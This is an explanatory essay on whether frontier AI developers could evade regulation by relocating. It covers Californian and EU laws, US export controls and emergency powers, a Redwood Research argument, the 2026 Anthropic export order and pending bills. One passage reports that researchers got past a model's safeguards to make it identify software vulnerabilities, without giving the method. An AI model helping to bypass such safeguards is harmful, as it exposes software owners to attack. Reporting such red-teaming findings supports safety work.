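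Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as "a winning crusade". Since the bill never took effect, nobody can check whether companies would have left because of it.

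Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener used them to write a new bill, SB 53. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, the bill requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require a yearly outside audit or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of any model. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

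More than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are still based in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to leaving, by becoming part of Texas-based SpaceX. But Musk publicly backed SB 1047, and when he announced in July 2024 that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California, he blamed a state law on gender identity in schools.

This is only weak evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 requires much less of companies. A developer that already publishes a safety protocol has little reason to move its head office to avoid publishing one. But it does show that companies will accept a binding AI law in the state where they are based. Other states were not deterred from passing their own frontier safety laws, and New York and Illinois have since done so, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide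 AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In 2026 the sponsors of all three laws asked AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent verification, until safety research catches up.

### Whether governments should fear regulatory flight

People who favour regulation have also worried about flight. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for frontier developers, and listed regulatory flight among the plan's open problems. It said regulation could be counterproductive if companies moved to places with lighter rules, because the government would lose sight of their research, which would continue with fewer safeguards. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

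One suggested remedy is to regulate the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. Few people would move abroad to use a different model, so developers who want them as customers would have to comply. A company may also follow a large market's strict rules everywhere, which scholars call the "Brussels Effect" or the "California Effect".

The European and Californian laws both use this remedy, and so far it has worked against companies that change their address. It works less well when a company would rather give up a product than change it, as Meta did, or when the danger arises before release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks before they begin training a model, but a rule about which models Europeans can buy does not obviously apply to a model that nobody has sold. The dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests is about this gap.

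The remedy also works only in a market that companies can't afford to lose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the United Kingdom lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", and that its government had promised a law on frontier AI but not produced one. A developer might realistically withdraw from a country that accounts for 2 per cent of its sales if that country's rules would raise its total costs by 3 per cent. The EU can impose the same rules with much less risk that developers will leave.

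*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more critical of the industry. It argues that companies and politicians use fear of losing the AI race to get rid of safety rules, partly by warning that talent and capital will leave. It cites OpenAI's claim that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. It also cites Anthropic, which told the US government in 2025 that developers might have to relocate overseas if they could not get enough electricity. Anthropic was asking for help with power supply and faster permits, so companies evidently use the prospect of moving to ask for support as well as to oppose rules.

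The article's evidence that rules can help companies is mixed. Its best example is a British scheme in which the financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision. The scheme cut the time to get authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that finished it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and may have picked firms that investors would have backed anyway. A scheme that firms apply to join is also weak evidence of how a compulsory audit would affect them. The article concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

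China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, according to research cited in the article, yet the country still has some of the world's leading AI developers. Strict rules can therefore delay products without destroying an industry, although the Manus affair suggests that Chinese companies would have had trouble leaving if they had wanted to.

The European and Californian cases support the article's view of whether companies will actually leave more than they support OpenAI's. The article is less convincing as a claim that regulation has no downsides, since European developers did lose access to some of Meta's models. Its argument about moving is strongest for laws like SB 53, which are cheap to comply with. Neither case shows what companies would do if a government banned them from training larger models, and whether they could leave the United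 States altogether is a separate question.

### Why a threat can work without being carried out

Legislators have to act before they know whether a company will carry out its threat to leave. Suppose a state collects $1 billion a year in taxes from an AI company and its staff, and legislators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a bill will drive the company away. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If they value the bill's safety benefits at $80 million a year, they will drop it, even though they think the company would very probably stay.

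The company knows its own plans and costs much better than the legislators do, so it can exaggerate the 10 per cent at little risk. Altman withdrew his remark within two days, and OpenAI suffered no obvious harm in Europe. If the bill fails, as SB 1047 did, the company never has to prove that it would have left. If the bill passes and the company stays, it can say that amendments made the law tolerable, which may be true.

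A government may also give way before anyone makes a threat. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, British ministers delayed their AI bill partly because they worried that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. This kind of influence is difficult to measure because it would be hard to prove that a particular company caused such a delay.

Legislators can still judge a threat to leave by looking at what the company already does in places with similar rules. When Newsom was deciding on SB 53 in September 2025, the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied for a month, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling to Europeans. Neither could easily have claimed that California's lighter law would force it to leave. Legislators can also ask what the company would lose by carrying out its threat. Meta lost very little when it withheld free models from Europe, but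 OpenAI, which stayed, would have lost a large paying market.

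## Whether an American frontier AI company could leave the country

A developer can avoid a Californian law by giving up customers in California, or a European law by withdrawing a product from Europe. If the federal government banned the training of larger models, a developer could continue only by moving its training abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post from an American AI safety organisation, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier company from leaving, and probably would. The post is most convincing about chips and money, but staff are largely free to leave, and the law on model weights is less settled than the post suggests.

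### What would count as leaving

OpenAI or Anthropic could set up a parent company in Dublin and keep renting American data centres, but this would bring little independence, because the US government could still give orders to the cloud companies that run its models. Redwood describes a hypothetical company that wants to escape the government's control altogether. That company would have to move abroad with its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

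A company could hardly leave in secret, since hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. Redwood compares such a move to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects public alarm to push the president into drastic action. The comparison is a reasonable guide to how officials would react. But Lockheed depends on government contracts much more than an AI company with customers worldwide does, so threatening to cancel contracts would do less to deter the AI company.

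### Export controls and emergency powers

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control the export of civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. A company that ships its own controlled servers from Ohio to its own building in Toronto is exporting them, even though it hasn't sold anything. Shipping them on from Toronto to Dubai is a "re-export", which may need another licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in San Francisco can also count as an export to that person's home country.

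The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models to "any destination worldwide" or give any foreign person access to them. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

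The second law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then allows the president to block bank transfers, exports and other transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, so a company that illegally moved $5 billion could owe $10 billion. Managers who deliberately violate the law could also go to prison.

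Suppose an AI company holds $20 billion in an American bank. As long as the company and everyone with a claim on the money are American, the president has little basis for freezing the money under IEEPA. If the company tells the bank to pay it to a new Canadian parent, a foreign company acquires an interest in the money, and the president can block the payment. The president can use both laws without a vote in Congress.

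| What the company takes | Main legal barrier | Main practical barrier | Possible way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences | Too many to hide, difficult to replace | Build up data centres abroad first |
| Money | Emergency order blocking transfers | Dependence on American banks and investors | Raise new money abroad |
| Weights and know-how | Export licences | Useless without chips to run them | Publish the weights, or train again |
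| Staff | Few limits on people, more on what they take | Families, visas, need for chips and capital | Join foreign companies one by one |

### Chips

Redwood points out that smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions. A 1-gigawatt data centre like the one planned in Abu Dhabi holds about 500,000 chips. Emptying it at 5,000 chips a shipment would take 100 shipments, and the government would only need to watch one site to notice.

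Developers also rent much of their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. A developer that left would lose this computing power unless the cloud companies agreed to keep serving it and the government let them.

The developer could build or rent data centres abroad before announcing anything. An interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggests that developers might want to do this anyway, partly to protect themselves from a political backlash against AI in the United States. But they compete on speed, so building where construction takes much longer would put them at a disadvantage.

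Even a company with enough chips abroad when it left would soon need newer ones. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. A developer with one gigawatt of data centers in Norway could keep serving customers for some years, but it would fall behind rivals that bought each new generation of chips. This is Redwood's strongest argument, because it holds even if the government doesn't catch the company while it is leaving.

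### Money

An IEEPA order would also cut the company off from its American bank accounts and investors. Foreign banks that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would refuse to deal with it, so the company might have trouble even paying salaries. One reader of the post thought capital was the main obstacle, and cited Crunchbase figures for 2025 venture investment of $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

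Gulf state funds could provide enough money, but the UAE has agreed to conditions from Washington in exchange for chips and would risk its own chip supply by funding the move. The company's shareholders might also object. Anthropic's valuation passed $900 billion in 2026, and much of that could disappear if the president froze its accounts.

The law's requirement of a foreign threat may weaken the government's case. If a company leaves because it dislikes American politics, the emergency arguably has a domestic cause. Redwood expects that the threat of frontier AI falling outside American control would meet the requirement, since presidents have used the law very broadly. That seems likely for a move to the Gulf, but the government would find it harder to explain why a laboratory in Canada was an extraordinary threat.

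### Model weights and the repealed rule

A company can copy its weights far more easily than it can move the chips that run them. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned American cloud companies that they might be helping to break the law if they trained such a model for a company with a parent outside a list of approved countries. A developer that had moved its headquarters to an unlisted country could therefore have had trouble even renting American chips.

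In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as repealed, while Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, says only that the administration has a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government does not seem to be enforcing any standing rule that requires a licence for large models' weights as such.

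A company that copied its weights to a friendly country before receiving any order might therefore have broken no export rule, and Redwood is too quick to say that moving this intellectual property would be illegal. Some weights may already be in foreign data centres that serve customers. But the Commerce Department could make further transfers illegal within a day by sending a letter. Its letter to Anthropic covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States, so a company could not assume that a copy in London was beyond American control.

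Lawyers doubted the June order mainly because it treated using a model over the internet as an export. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. But a departing company would be moving the weights, which export law covers more naturally than any other part of a model, according to both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review.

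The company could still challenge the government's reasons. The department cited a provision against Anthropic that covers military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but this would be a poor basis for stopping a move to Canada. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which would fit better. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the June order would survive in court, partly because the department had applied no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous.

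### Whether weights are "informational materials"

IEEPA has an exemption that might help a departing company, because the president cannot use the law to block exports of "any information or informational materials", whatever their format. Weights are a file of numbers and could qualify. But the statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and news feeds, which people read or look at, whereas a company would send its weights abroad to run them on a computer. Harvard Law Review says Fable and its outputs are "arguably" informational materials, and one of Anthropic's customers has made that argument in a lawsuit against the June order.

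The exemption also has exceptions. One covers materials whose export the government controls under two sections of an older export law, though for one section only if the controls serve purposes such as stopping the spread of weapons. Congress repealed both sections when it replaced that law in 2018, but left the reference to them in IEEPA. Read literally, this exception no longer covers anything, which would help the company. The government could argue that Congress meant the current export controls to replace the old ones. A separate exception for acts that break the espionage laws remains in force, but it would apply only if the weights contained something like defence secrets.

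Even if the company won on every point, the exemption would free it only from IEEPA. The EAR rest on a different statute, so the Commerce Department could still require a licence for the weights.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have an exception for software that is already widely available. A company could use it by publishing its weights before the government acted, so that its foreign successor could download them like anyone else. But publication would give every rival the same model, and the company would lose the advantage it was trying to take abroad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped establish in 1990s encryption cases that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech, considers restrictions on AI models a similar threat.

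If the company moved its weights abroad illegally instead, Redwood expects that the government would notice when a highly capable model appeared there without a long training run. The company's leaders could then face arrest. They could avoid that by training a new model from what the staff remembered. Staff who knew which methods had worked would waste less time on those that failed, but the company would still need a great many chips.

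### Staff who leave without the company

Neither law gives the president an easy way to keep American researchers in the country. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel transactions, including living expenses abroad, and Redwood accepts that people could probably leave with their own money. In the Manus affair, by contrast, Beijing reportedly stopped two founders from travelling. Export law could still restrict what American researchers told a foreign employer about controlled technology, but what they remembered would be hard to police.

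One reader objected that staff are already leaving without resistance. Mistral, the French AI company, was founded by former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind and employs many more. The reader argued that it hires from American laboratories and buys American chips, and that the US government either supports this or doesn't object. The government's attitude would have to change considerably before it imposed sanctions on such a company.

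The Redwood piece agreed that staff could probably move abroad and join foreign companies, but argued that they could not take the intellectual property, the money or enough chips with them. Without those, the departing company would probably lose its lead, and the foreign company that hired its staff would probably not catch up. The piece also predicted that politicians would react more strongly to a mass departure than to people joining Mistral a few at a time.

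Mistral's record fits the reply fairly well. The company has built a serious business but has not trained a model as large as those of the American leaders. Its founders are French and were already working in Paris, so their example is not evidence that researchers in San Francisco would emigrate. The objection is stronger over a longer period. If a few dozen senior people left each year for a country with plenty of power and capital, they could gradually build a competitor, and no single departure would give the president an obvious occasion to act.

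Government pressure could speed this up. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States, until a second letter on 26 June exempted them for Mythos. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could stop people who might fix a model's security problems from using it, and would make foreign researchers harder to recruit. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that the company told investors in October that its political positions might lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government had approved 219 H-1B visa beneficiaries at Anthropic since the 2021 fiscal year. Researchers who lost their visas would have to leave the country and might well join a foreign rival.

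### How courts have read the emergency law

President Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to hand over its power to tax.

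Redwood argues that this ruling would not help a departing company, because the government would be prohibiting transactions instead of taxing them. IEEPA supports this argument because it expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the Court listed those powers without questioning them.

But the company could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they let a president use a power of great economic or political importance. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on this doctrine, and said that emergency laws are no exception to it. The company could argue that no president had ever used IEEPA to keep an American business from emigrating, just as none had used it for tariffs. The other three justices in the majority found the doctrine unnecessary, so the argument doesn't have a majority behind it.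 It would probably work better against an order forbidding the company to leave at all than against one blocking a particular transfer of money or technology.

Even a winning case might come too late. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the courts suspended their own decisions, and importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. A frontier developer that could not move its money or weights for a year would lose much of its lead before winning its case.

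### Whether a president would use these powers

As evidence of political will, Redwood cites the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls American dominance in AI a "national security imperative". Redwood also says that Congress has passed bipartisan limits on chip sales, and that most of the public supports measures to prevent the export of powerful models. Stopping a company from leaving would also be easier than nationalising it, because a president generally can't seize private property without Congress.

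A reader asked how this fits with Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Redwood's reply conceded that the decision was weak evidence of a more permissive government, but gave three differences. Nvidia's profits, jobs and taxes stay in the United States. Chip sales can make other countries rely on American companies, which is no argument for letting a company move its headquarters overseas. And the government can stop chip sales later, but would struggle to force a company to come back. The point about reliance is the most persuasive, because a president who wants American companies to dominate the world market has a reason to let them sell abroad but no similar reason to let them move abroad.

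The June order is stronger evidence than any of this, because the government used export law against a frontier developer. It acted three days after the models' release, over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same ones. According to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Officials who acted that fast over a disputed flaw would presumably act at least as fast if the whole company tried to leave.

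Anthropic itself negotiated rather than challenge the order in court, and the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to inform it of malicious activity. These commitments tied the company more closely to the US government.

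Redwood doubts that an ally that took in a departing company would get gentler treatment, because the United States has pressured allies into enforcing its chip restrictions on China and its sanctions on Iran. The United States could also limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off American cloud services, rather than penalising the host country.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

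Even before the June order, Anthropic had a reason to think about leaving the country. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says this was the first time the government had applied the label to an American company.

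Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. HackerNoon's *London Is Coming for Anthropic* reports that in one case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government made an American company a potential saboteur. The Pentagon replied that the label still applied under a different statute. The litigation was continuing in the summer, when Mondaq's *License To Model* predicted a decision by autumn.

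In April, British officials prepared proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and add a second stock market listing in the UK, according to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*. They planned to present them to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a visit in late May. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in the UK, including 60 researchers, as Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic* reports. After the June order, Austrian politicians asked the EU to offer the company a "new home", according to Knudsen's *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (2026).

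Neither proposal would have solved the problem of leaving. A London listing would give Anthropic more shareholders, but its chips and weights would remain within reach of American law. The British government was setting up its own AI research laboratory with about £40 million, a tiny sum in frontier AI. If Anthropic moved to Vienna, it would be subject to the EU's AI Act, which is stricter than any American law on AI.

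Britain could credibly offer a calmer relationship with its government, which would matter to a company that complained of arbitrary treatment by Washington. Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to an order without clear standards, so it might prefer a country with more rules if officials applied them predictably.

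OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The White House asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal way to release a model.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed much broader rules in the autumn of 2026, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. These bills would give companies quite different reasons to leave.

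Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would gain little by moving. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If that applied to anyone offering a model to Americans, a developer could escape it only by giving up its largest market. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company might avoid some of those duties by doing its research abroad. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which would give the company some time to expand its foreign offices and data centres.

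The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would give developers the strongest reason to leave the country. According to the American magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A developer would have to abandon its main line of research or move it abroad, whereas it can meet an audit requirement by paying for the audits and continue its work.

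A government that enforced such a ban would think superintelligence too dangerous to build, so it would also have the strongest reason to stop anyone from leaving. It would be very unlikely to let a company take its chips and weights to another country to build superintelligence there. Redwood concludes that companies will be unable to use relocation as leverage against regulation. This seems right for a ban that the president supports.

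The government is less certain to block a departure if Congress passes a law that the president dislikes. The executive branch decides whether to use the EAR or IEEPA, and a president who had opposed the law might approve the licences that a departing company needed. Legislators worried about this could write exit controls into the bill, for example by requiring a licence to move the weights of any model it covers.

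### What the companies have said

No American frontier developer is known to have announced a plan to leave the country. Anthropic warned in 2025 that developers might relocate if they couldn't get enough electricity, but it was asking for more power in the United States. Its October filing lists selective enforcement and licensing restrictions among the risks to its business, but listing those risks doesn't mean it plans to move.

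Anthropic is expanding abroad, but on a small scale so far. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October to work with Singapore's government on safety and model evaluation, but gives no headcount or investment figure. Anthropic also made a filing that month as part of its preparations to sell shares to the public in the United States. A US listing would mean it had more American shareholders to persuade before it could move.
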